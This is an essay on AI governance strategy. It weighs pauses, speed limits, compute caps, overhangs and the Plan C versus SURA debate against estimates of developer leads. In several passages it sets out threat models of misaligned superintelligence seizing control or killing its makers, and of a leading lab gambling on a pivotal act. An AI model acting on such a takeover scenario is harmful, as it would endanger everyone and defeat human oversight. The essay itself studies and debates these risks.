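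Carlsmith favours using the time gained by slowing AI for alignment research, much of it done by AI, because human researchers are too few and too slow. The rules must therefore leave enough computing power for this research and include a way to approve the next step once it is safe, which Carlsmith calls green-lighting. They would apply again at each new level of capability, rather than end after one long pause to solve alignment for good.

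Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time to enhance human intelligence first, because they think alignment needs people cleverer than today's geniuses. Carlsmith estimates that biological enhancement would take more than a decade, since researchers would have to develop the methods, create the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the alignment work. Copying a human brain into a computer might be quicker with AI's help, but Carlsmith thinks it is still a long way off. A slowdown of a year or two would therefore be of little use to Yudkowsky and Soares, even if it achieved everything Amodei hopes for.

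### The overhang objection

A pause could make later progress more sudden. Factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep finding better methods, so when the pause ended, somebody could use the accumulated chips and methods all at once to train a far stronger model. Researchers call this unused stock an *overhang*. People would lose the gradual progress that lets them get to know each generation of AI before the next one arrives.

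The size of the jump after a pause depends on what the pause stops. By Genewein and colleagues' figures, cheaper computing power, higher spending and better algorithms together multiply the resources behind AI a little over 11-fold a year. If a two-year pause stopped only the training of larger models, developers could have about 127 times the resources when it ended. If companies also stopped raising their spending because they could not use the chips for training, and algorithms took two years to make one year's usual progress, the increase would be about sevenfold.

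Even the larger jump would not take AI further than it would have gone without the pause. Developers would have used the same 127-fold increase by the same date, and people would already be living with the result. But after a pause, researchers would have less time with the models in between, which are the ones Amodei wants them to learn from. So anyone who accepts Amodei's case for slowing down now should also take the overhang seriously.

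Governments could reduce the problem by letting capability rise in steps after a pause, with safety checks at each step. Pacing would use such steps from the start. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks that halting AI and then resuming in a worse position would be a blunder. He is more open to pacing, which he compares to "flattening the curve", but complains that both sides argue about it when no one knows what it means in practice.

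David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, thinks a much bigger jump is coming whether or not anyone pauses. He expects that companies will at some point stop waiting for people to take part in AI's decisions, and AI that works in milliseconds will no longer have to run at human speed. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, he predicts that this "human out of the loop overhang" will dwarf the one in hardware. If he is right, progress won't be gradual even without a pause, and the larger jump will come sooner, when people know less about alignment. But if a pause ended just as AI became able to work without people, both jumps could happen together, so the hardware overhang is still an objection to pausing.

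Algorithms also limit how long a pause can last. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If a leading developer pauses and a secret project with a fraction *f* of its computing power does not, the project catches up after

8 × log₂(1/*f*) months.

A project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need about 27 months, and one with a hundredth about 53. But Ho and colleagues put the halving time between 5 and 14 months, so the project with a tenth might need anywhere from 17 months to almost four years. It would probably take longer in practice, because a pause would leave researchers with fewer chips for experiments, though AI that does research could speed the work up again.

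Inspectors can find data centres, which are huge and depend on chips from a handful of suppliers. A few people working on better algorithms would be much harder to detect, and surveillance thorough enough to catch them would itself be frightening. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition of countries could probably hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades.

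### How much time would the proposals buy?

In November 2026, Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He instead proposed a speed limit, under which a company that had built a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. A regulator could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic committed to a 14-day wait as an experiment.

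The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has estimated what such measures would achieve. Most of the figures come from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), and the last comes from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026).

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait before a new model helps build the next | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
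| The same wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| The same wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 15% cap on the share of computing power for capability research | Rapid self-improvement by AI | About a year |

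These estimates come from a model of AI progress and depend on its assumptions. The estimate for the longer wait assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's rule would apply only to AI models with significantly greater capabilities, so it might delay progress less. The estimate for the 14-day wait assumes the wait stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress. Both estimates are medians of wide ranges, and Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect of delaying pretraining.

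Waiting to use a new model slows progress less than one might expect because the company keeps working with its older models. If the new model would make research 20 per cent faster, a 75-day wait loses only that extra 20 per cent, or about 15 days of progress. Doing this with five successive models would lose about two and a half months. The same wait delays progress more as models become more useful for research, which probably explains why the later milestone is delayed more. Delaying pretraining slows progress even less because researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime, and the run can use those improvements when it starts.

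The cap on computing power is much stronger because it continuously takes resources away from capability research. In an example from Larsen and Dean, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing power for capability research and 4 per cent for other research, including safety. When the company cuts capability research to 19 per cent, other research rises to 11 per cent and most of the rest goes to serving customers. Auditors would check the company's figures. Capability progress would slow while safety researchers got almost three times as many chips, which is the combination that works best in the model of the safe limit.

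Greenblatt guessed that trusted AIs could do 20 years of alignment research in six months, which gives a rough idea of how much research these delays would allow. The longer wait would add 3.5 to 5 months, of which roughly 1.5 to 3 would come after AI had fully automated AI research. At 40 times human speed, those months would allow 5 to 10 years of research, a quarter to half of what Greenblatt thought was needed. A full year would allow 40 years of research. A company would get these benefits only if it already had an AI it could trust.

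### A year or two, or many years?

On these estimates, Amodei's proposed wait would gain five months at most, well short of the year or two he hopes for. Lifland supports the wait as a first step, but thinks making the risk very small will take many years, even with AI speeding up safety research. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

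Both claims could be true of the same rate of progress, because they have different targets. Amodei says a year or two could *greatly reduce* the risk. Lifland wants developers to know *with high confidence* how to build superintelligence safely before anyone builds it. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent and each year of delay halves it. After two years the risk is 5 per cent, which is a great reduction, but it takes eight years to get below 0.1 per cent.

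They still disagree about what to do. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that America is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China were determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. He also prefers caps on computing power to Amodei's plan to block models whose safety has not kept up with their capability. That plan relies on evaluators to judge when a model is too dangerous, and Lifland expects their judgements to be contested because people can't yet assess such risks well. A cap depends less on evaluators' judgement, but it slows safe and dangerous research alike.

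Amodei's hope depends on alignment research making fast progress soon. Anthropic's automated trials in 2026 partly support it, but only for known faults with clear scores. For faults that nobody can yet measure, there is little reason to expect a year or two to be enough, and Lifland's estimate looks more realistic.

### What delay costs

Slowing AI would delay whatever benefits a more capable AI could bring. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The investor Marc Andreessen said in 2023 that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and has compared resistance to AI to the British laws that once required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of motor vehicles.

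About 60 million people die each year. If a more capable AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to 6 million deaths it could have prevented. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill 8 billion people, so the delay would save more lives on average than it lost if it reduced the chance of such a catastrophe by more than 0.075 percentage points. The delay might also lead to fewer than 6 million deaths, because trials, factories and hospitals limit how quickly a new medicine reaches people, and doctors could keep using existing AI in the meantime.

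Bostrom made the case for haste more carefully in a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence. As Carlsmith explains it, the paper considers only people alive now and assumes that safe superintelligence would greatly lengthen and improve their lives. Each year of waiting reduces the risk that superintelligence kills them, but some of them die of other causes first. They should keep waiting as long as the yearly fall in the risk from AI is larger than the yearly risk of dying from something else. Bostrom finds that this usually justifies at most a few years of delay. His conclusion holds even if the risk from AI starts at 99 per cent, because it depends on how fast that risk falls.

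The example in which each year halves a 20 per cent risk shows how the rule works. Delay cuts the risk by 10 points in the first year, 5 in the second, 2.5 in the third, and so on. The best time to stop waiting depends on the danger people face in the meantime:

| Whose survival counts | Risk from other causes per year | Best length of delay |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now, with Bostrom's figure | 2.5% | 3 years |
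| People alive now, with Carlsmith's figure | 0.75% | 4 years |
| Human civilisation, with Carlsmith's figure | 0.1% | 7 years |

Bostrom's figure assumes that people have 40 years left on average, while Carlsmith divides yearly deaths by the world's population. For civilisation, Carlsmith assumes a 10 per cent chance per century of a catastrophe unrelated to AI, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Civilisation's yearly risk is therefore smaller than the average person's, so people who care about future generations should be willing to wait longer.

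The answer changes if alignment research is slow. If each year of research cut the risk by only half a percentage point, then with either figure, people who cared only about their own survival should not wait at all, however high the risk was. They would gain more from speeding up alignment research than from waiting. Civilisation should still wait, because half a percentage point is more than 0.1 percentage points.

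Carlsmith thinks leaving out future people is a glaring omission. He says even people alive today don't behave as Bostrom's model suggests they should, or they would be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrived. He thinks several years of delay would be worth it if everyone could slow down together and restart sensibly. But he criticises advocates of restraint who would insist on it even if the risk of misalignment were 1 per cent or less, or until somebody had formal proof of safety. Waiting for proof could do more harm than eliminating the last bit of risk would prevent, especially if engineered diseases become a greater threat in the meantime.

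### What speed limits did for roads

The history of British traffic law gives little support to Andreessen. John Q (2026), in *The red flag (not that one)*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, points out that Parliament passed the red flag laws because steam-driven farm engines might scare horses, and dropped the flag in 1878, before Karl Benz built the first petrol car. By 1931 Britain had abolished its general speed limits for cars. In 1934 cars killed more than 7,000 people, about 70 per cent of them pedestrians and cyclists, although barely a tenth of households owned a car.

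A year later the government introduced a speed limit of 30 miles an hour in built-up areas and enforced it with unmarked police cars. Road deaths fell by more than 10 per cent in the first year. After decades of further measures, they are now below 2,000 a year, and deaths per kilometre travelled have fallen by about 99 per cent.

So a rule that slows a technology can save lives without stopping people from using it. But Britain adopted its limit only after thousands of deaths had shown the need for one. Car crashes happen one at a time, so a country can count them and change its laws. If people waited for comparable evidence about an AI that could seize control, they might not survive to act on it.

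### Too much regulation or too little

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks advocates of careful regulation worry about overregulation when they should worry about underregulation. Her earlier AI Impacts post, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, said only that the first guess about whether to try to slow some AI research should be a strong "probably". By November 2026 she was much firmer. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" compared with those of underregulation, and says that badly designed rules will often just slow AI more than intended.

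Grace is also not worried that a halt might become permanent. She compares people who fear this to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again. She argues that people will not forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe.

Her argument is strong when the choice is between a few unnecessary years of delay and a substantial chance of extinction. On Carlsmith's figures, five unnecessary years would expose civilisation to an extra risk of about 0.5 per cent. Someone who thinks AI carries a 10 per cent risk, and that five years of delay could halve it, should accept that extra risk. Waiting too long is also a mistake that people can correct, unlike extinction.

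Grace's comparison of stakes supports rules that slow all the leading developers better than it supports rules in general, because bad rules can do something worse than slow everyone down. A law that binds only the most careful companies could hand the lead to careless ones. Carlsmith worries most that an international effort to restrain AI would concentrate power, because it might put all frontier development into a single project or rely on one country's military supremacy. He also fears that democracies would lose ground to authoritarian states that ignored the rules. A world government that abused its control over AI might last a very long time.

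### Dividing effort between alignment and slowing

Seth Herd, who thinks people with obedient AIs might one day attack one another, has long been torn between working to stop AI and working on alignment. In *Seth Herd's Shortform*, he reasoned that people must shut AI down if alignment is very hard, and should mainly work on alignment if it is less hard. He writes on his LessWrong profile that he would shut it all down if it were up to him, but he works on alignment because he cannot see how to get all of humanity to stop.

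In November 2026, Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated the choice in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*. Cousin_it, another LessWrong writer, argued for activism to slow the AI race. They exchanged statements in private and revised them in response to each other until neither wanted to change anything more. Each persuaded the other on many points, and their positions ended up much closer, which had not happened in an earlier debate between them.

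A small model suggests why people who start on opposite sides might meet in the middle. The amount of alignment research that gets done before AI becomes dangerous is the research per year multiplied by the number of years. Suppose campaigners and donors have 10 units of effort, and there is one year left. Each unit they spend on alignment adds one unit of research per year, and each unit they spend on slowing AI adds *k* years. If they put *x* units into slowing, the total is

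(10 − *x*)(1 + *kx*).

With *k* = 0.2, they should put 2.5 units into slowing AI and 7.5 into alignment, which gives a total of 11.25 instead of 10. If slowing is twice as effective, the best amount to put into it rises to 3.75 units. If *k* is 0.1 or less, they should put everything into alignment. However effective slowing becomes, it should never get more than half of the units, because extra years are useless if nobody does research in them.

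That changes if AI companies supply another 10 units of alignment work regardless. The total becomes (20 − *x*)(1 + *kx*), and with *k* = 0.2 the campaigners should put 7.5 of their 10 units into slowing AI. The companies have a commercial reason to fund alignment that makes their products more useful, but much less reason to fund a campaign to slow them down. Donors should therefore lean towards slowing AI if they believe the companies' research will also work on far more capable AI. If they don't, they have a better case for funding different alignment research themselves.

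## Should cautious developers try to stay ahead?

A careful AI company that slows down by itself may only let a careless one overtake it. Many people who fear misaligned AI therefore want the careful companies to stay in front. They reason roughly as follows:

1. Several developers will be able to build very powerful AI, and some of them will be careless.
2. A weak aligned AI cannot protect people from a much stronger misaligned one.
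3. Careful developers therefore need the strongest AI, or nearly the strongest, by the time careless ones reach a dangerous level.
4. A developer that stops will not have it.

The second claim has exceptions, such as air filters against engineered viruses. A more serious gap is that the careful developer's own AI might be misaligned. If it is, that developer would cause the disaster itself by winning the race, despite its better intentions.

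*Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026) makes an economic case for staying ahead. Companies can reduce the danger by monitoring their models more closely during training and by waiting when something looks risky. Both cost money, and Decker thinks only a company with a lead and some market power can afford them. Decker argues that if the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. If that is right, a company that lost its lead now might still have time to regain it before it mattered. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says its views are independent.

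### What the lead is for

Amodei wants Anthropic to set an example that its rivals copy. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and says the aim is not to finish a safe AI before someone else finishes an unsafe one. Anthropic publishes safety methods that other companies can adopt, and competes for staff partly through its safety practices. When recruits accept a job, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

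A developer needs influence to set an example, but not necessarily the lead. Amodei concedes that setting an example works to some extent from behind, though less powerfully, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that when Anthropic is ahead, rivals copy its speed as well as its safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate, so he thinks spreading them doesn't justify the added speed, especially if the company could set the same example from second place. He also worries that some recruits praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what attracts staff.

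At the end of November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, in addition to the 14-day wait before a new model may help improve the next one, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*. Its share price rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, so the delay evidently did not worry investors. If other companies adopt similar waits, that will be evidence for Amodei's theory, though they will have copied only a very small step. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

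A lead could also help careful developers defend people against other companies' AI, but it has to last until people have put the defences in place. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were six to seven months behind the best models in cybersecurity. Project Glasswing had been running for about that long by early November. Judging by that project, a lead of this length can be enough for a well-staffed company such as Mozilla but far too short for volunteers.

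In the most demanding plan, the leading company races ahead until its AI is close to dangerous, stops while its rivals are still months behind, and uses those months to align its AI. Amodei seems to reject this plan in his remark about rushing. But the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company is following the plan and would finish by gambling on a pivotal act. CA23 calls the strategy deeply flawed but grants that it is one of very few fully worked-out plans for lasting safety. It might even be the best one if the risk of misalignment were negligible.

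### Plan A, Plan C and SURA

The blogger Scott Alexander's October 2026 essay *Against SURA* defends using a lead over competitors to work on alignment. Alexander supports a pause that everybody joins, and had earlier complained that people confuse this with a pause by one side. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on his blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter proposes that America and China both slow the training of new models while continuing to run the old ones. The opponent keeps answering that China will race ahead while America pauses.

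*Against SURA* divides strategies into two groups. *Plan A* is to work for a global pause. *Plan C* covers what people should do if there isn't one, and its central idea is the last-minute use of a lead. Vitalik Buterin, the advocate of defensive acceleration, opposes Plan C. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes it in four steps:

1. Companies that take alignment seriously widen their lead over the others as much as possible.
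2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause.
3. They turn their full attention to making one AI as safe as they can.
4. They release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up.

*SURA* is Alexander's name for a rival strategy, "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Under SURA, companies that take alignment seriously must stop, even if they expect the race to go on without them, and their employees should quit, even if they work on alignment and think their company is better than its competitors. A country that takes alignment seriously should likewise ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if it expects China to carry on. Alexander objects that this strategy includes no plan for what happens if the race continues.

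Alexander wants Plan A to succeed but thinks it probably won't, so he thinks Plan C worked in a large share of the futures in which people survive. Plan A needs public concern, well-informed politicians and technology for checking that nobody is cheating, while Plan C needs AI companies full of people who care about alignment. If those people resign and the most careful companies stop, Plan C has little chance. Alexander suspects that SURA would hurt even Plan A.

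An invented example shows what the dispute depends on. Suppose SURA raises the chance of a global pause from 20 to 25 per cent but halves the chance that Plan C works if there is no pause. Assume also that people always survive if they get the pause:

| | Chance of a global pause | Chance that Plan C works without one | People survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan C is promising, no SURA | 20% | 40% | 52% |
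| Plan C is promising, with SURA | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Plan C is nearly hopeless, no SURA | 20% | 4% | 23% |
| Plan C is nearly hopeless, with SURA | 25% | 2% | 27% |

Alexander is right in the first pair of rows and wrong in the second. People who think alignment is extremely hard, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, lose little by giving up Plan C. Alexander acknowledges that SURA makes more sense for them, and also for people who think that racing is simply evil, that it uses up valuable time, or that resignations help bring about a pause.

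A year earlier, *Plan 1 and Plan 2* had argued that trying to stop the race and trying to make it go well are compatible. Far more money went into making the race go well, so an extra dollar might achieve more if it went towards stopping it, even for a donor who placed more hope in making it go well. A commenter pointed out one direct conflict between the plans, since careful people who are not trying to stop the race have a reason to run faster. A donor can fund both plans, but a company deciding whether to train its next model has to choose between them.

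### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers who devised debate as a way to supervise AI, thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of the unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes a better one. A leading company announces that it has stopped capability research. The pause could cover only its largest training runs, or smaller experiments too. The company defines the pause to suit its own teams, so it doesn't have to negotiate a definition with everyone else first. It later adapts the definition to fit what other companies and countries do. Its staff keep their jobs and move to alignment or products. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

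This avoids much of what Alexander fears. The people who care about alignment stay inside the company, customers keep paying, and the company can still fall back on Plan C. It does risk part of its lead. Suppose it pauses for two months, and would lose those two months if nobody followed but win a year for everyone if the others joined. If *p* is the chance that they join, and a month of lead is worth as much as a month of general pause, the attempt is worthwhile when

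12*p* > 2(1 − *p*),

or when *p* is more than one in seven. At a 3 per cent chance it would be a bad bet. A company could risk less by stopping only its pretraining, where a short delay costs very little progress, but such a cheap gesture might not persuade anyone.

Irving argues that it would be no easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do, even though nobody would have to go first. To keep such a promise, a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, which companies do not usually do. His own proposal has a milder form of the same problem. Rivals may slow down a little, or say that they are thinking about it, and the company that paused then has to decide whether they have followed. It could make the decision easier by announcing in advance how long it will wait and what it will count as a pause.

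### Who has to justify what

Mowshowitz accepts that many good outcomes may depend on Plan C, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks Alexander puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. He argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop, and ideally tell others to stop too, unless they have "a damn good reason" to continue. Their critics do not first have to prove that stopping will work.

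He also argues that even if the world needs people working on both plans, that doesn't mean each employee or company has to serve both. One more loud resignation could help Plan A more than it hurts Plan C. Mowshowitz expects the reasonable forms of SURA to help even Plan C on balance, though he is unsure.

There is some evidence that resignations get attention, though attention is still far from a pause. Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2026), describes an example in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. In September 2026, the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether AI could kill all humans. In his answer, Amodei brought up Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned, and said Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon disputed this almost immediately.

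Soares is unsure whether a company may build a technology that threatens everyone because it would do so more safely than others. But he is confident that a company that does so has an even greater duty to do everything in its power to change the circumstances that seem to require it. Amodei could reply that he has asked Congress for rules that would bind his own company, Anthropic. Soares does not think Anthropic's leaders are living up to the views they express.

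A burden of proof matters most when evidence is thin, as it is here on both sides. It cannot settle the question alone, because stopping also has consequences if a careless company then takes the lead. But it does limit which companies can appeal to Plan C. A company that is well behind has no lead to use for alignment work, and one that is no more careful than its rivals has no special reason to want a lead.

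### Every developer thinks it is the good one

Buterin objects to the reasoning behind Plan C. People who reason this way believe that powerful AI is dangerous and that they are the good ones, and conclude that they should build it before the bad ones do. Buterin finds a blunter, more nationalistic version of this reasoning in a post by an American technology entrepreneur. He says the post and Plan C differ greatly in tone but recommend basically the same thing.

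In an older essay, Alexander called logical debate an *asymmetric weapon* because it works better for people who are right, and violence a *symmetric weapon* because a punch from a bad person hurts as much as one from a good person. Buterin argues that Plan C is the opposite of what Alexander stood for then, because a head start in AI gives its owner power whether or not the owner deserves it. If five companies each race because they believe they are the most careful, at least four of them are wrong, and all five have sped up the race.

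Companies can offer some evidence that they are different from their rivals. CA23, which is critical of Anthropic's strategy, says Anthropic's models are obviously less misaligned than OpenAI's in everyday use. But good behaviour in today's models is weak evidence about much stronger ones, and a company judging itself has billions of dollars at stake. Outside evaluators with the same access as employees would be better judges, and Amodei wants the law to require such access. These evaluators might find that no company is careful enough to deserve the lead.

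*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that he too prefers bargains that benefit everyone. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that take alignment seriously. If both fail, he does not think the better side should surrender. He considers war evil, but would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but would not ask one to disarm while its enemies keep theirs.

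Ben Pace answered with analogies of his own. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are arming themselves to overthrow the government. A group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asked whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In another, a safety company starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than the competition.

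The two sets of analogies differ in how dangerous the weapon is to its owner. A Ukrainian shell mainly endangers the soldiers it is aimed at, and a country can deter its enemies with nuclear weapons without ever firing one. A misaligned superintelligence could kill its makers along with everyone else. Alexander's comparisons therefore fit if careful developers are likely to succeed at alignment, and Pace's fit if they are likely to fail. Pace's examples also involve groups that want to seize power, which describes developers planning a pivotal act fairly well, but poorly describes a company that only wants to set an example.

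### How long are the leads?

Plan C needs a lead of months, which can now be compared with some measured gaps. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap depends a lot on the skill, and Epoch AI estimates it at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

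A careful company's lead over its nearest rival is much shorter than either figure. CA23 estimates that, as things stand, Anthropic will have less than a month of lead to use when it reaches the most capable AI it can control.

A company also cannot spend its whole lead on alignment. Suppose it is six months ahead. An aligned AI protects nobody on the day of its release, because people need time to install its patches, build its sensors and change their procedures. Say that takes two months. Rivals may gain another month by hiring the company's staff, stealing its model or training their own on its answers, which researchers call *distillation*. Three months remain. The table makes the same deductions from the other leads:

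| Lead | Length | Deploying defences | Leaks and copying | Left for alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 6 months | 2 months | 1 month | 3 months |
| Best models over open-weight ones, cybersecurity | 6–7 months | 2 months | 1 month | 3–4 months |
| Best closed models over the best open-weight one, overall | 3 months | 2 months | 1 month | None |
| Anthropic over its nearest rival, by CA23's estimate | Under 1 month | 2 months | 1 month | None |

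Greenblatt guessed that the first AI researchers people can trust would work at 40 times human speed. At that speed, three months would allow the equivalent of ten years of human alignment research, half of what he thought necessary. Two months for defences is probably optimistic too, because people have been slow to repair software in 2026.

The company also has to guess when its rival will arrive. If it plans to finish on the expected day, it will be too late about half the time. Suppose its estimate has a standard deviation of one and a half months, and it will accept a one-in-ten chance that the rival gets there first. Assuming a normal distribution, it then has to finish about 1.9 months early, which leaves about one month of the three.

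The true leads could be longer than the measured ones, because Raschka compared publicly available models and the leading companies have stronger ones they have not released. The trailing companies also learn from the leaders' published ideas and from their models' answers, so they might slow down if the leaders stopped releasing anything. But a government that saw a rival about to get superintelligence might pour money and chips into catching up, or try to steal the model.

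Amodei is fairly relaxed about China. Mowshowitz reports approvingly that Amodei argues America has other ways to restrain China, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. A lead of a few months could allow a precaution such as a 60-day wait, but not the many years of slowdown that Lifland wants.

### How seeking a lead uses up time

A company that moves ahead also affects its rivals. Its success attracts investors to the whole industry, its published results show rivals what is possible, and its products give them a stronger model to learn from and use for writing code. Rivals that fear losing may also cut their safety testing.

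Suppose that, without a race, a careless company would build dangerous AI in 36 months. A careful company decides to get there first, and the careless one speeds up in response. The careful company now arrives in 18 months and the careless one in 24. The careful company has a six-month lead, but the careless company's AI arrives a year sooner.

After the same deductions as before, the careful company gets 18 months of ordinary alignment research and three months of research with AI that is nearly dangerous. Without the race, researchers would have had 36 ordinary months. To make up the missing 18 months, each of the three final months has to achieve as much as six ordinary ones.

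They could be worth far more than that if AI at that level does alignment research 40 times as fast as people. But if the developers can't trust its work, they have halved the time for ordinary research and gained almost nothing. Most of the case for racing to build a lead therefore depends on automated alignment research.

The comparison is unfair to the careful company in one respect. Without the race, the careless company reaches dangerous AI first, and 36 months of research protect people only if that company uses the results. Publishing safety methods helps, and so do laws that require companies to use them, but a company that doesn't believe in the danger may ignore the methods and fight the laws.

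Careful companies can also lengthen their lead without going faster by agreeing to pause together, because their lead is then measured against the first company outside the agreement. Anthropic may be less than a month ahead of its nearest rival, but if every closed developer ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro joined, the group would have a lead of about three months. The careful companies would have to recruit companies they now consider careless and check that no member was cheating.
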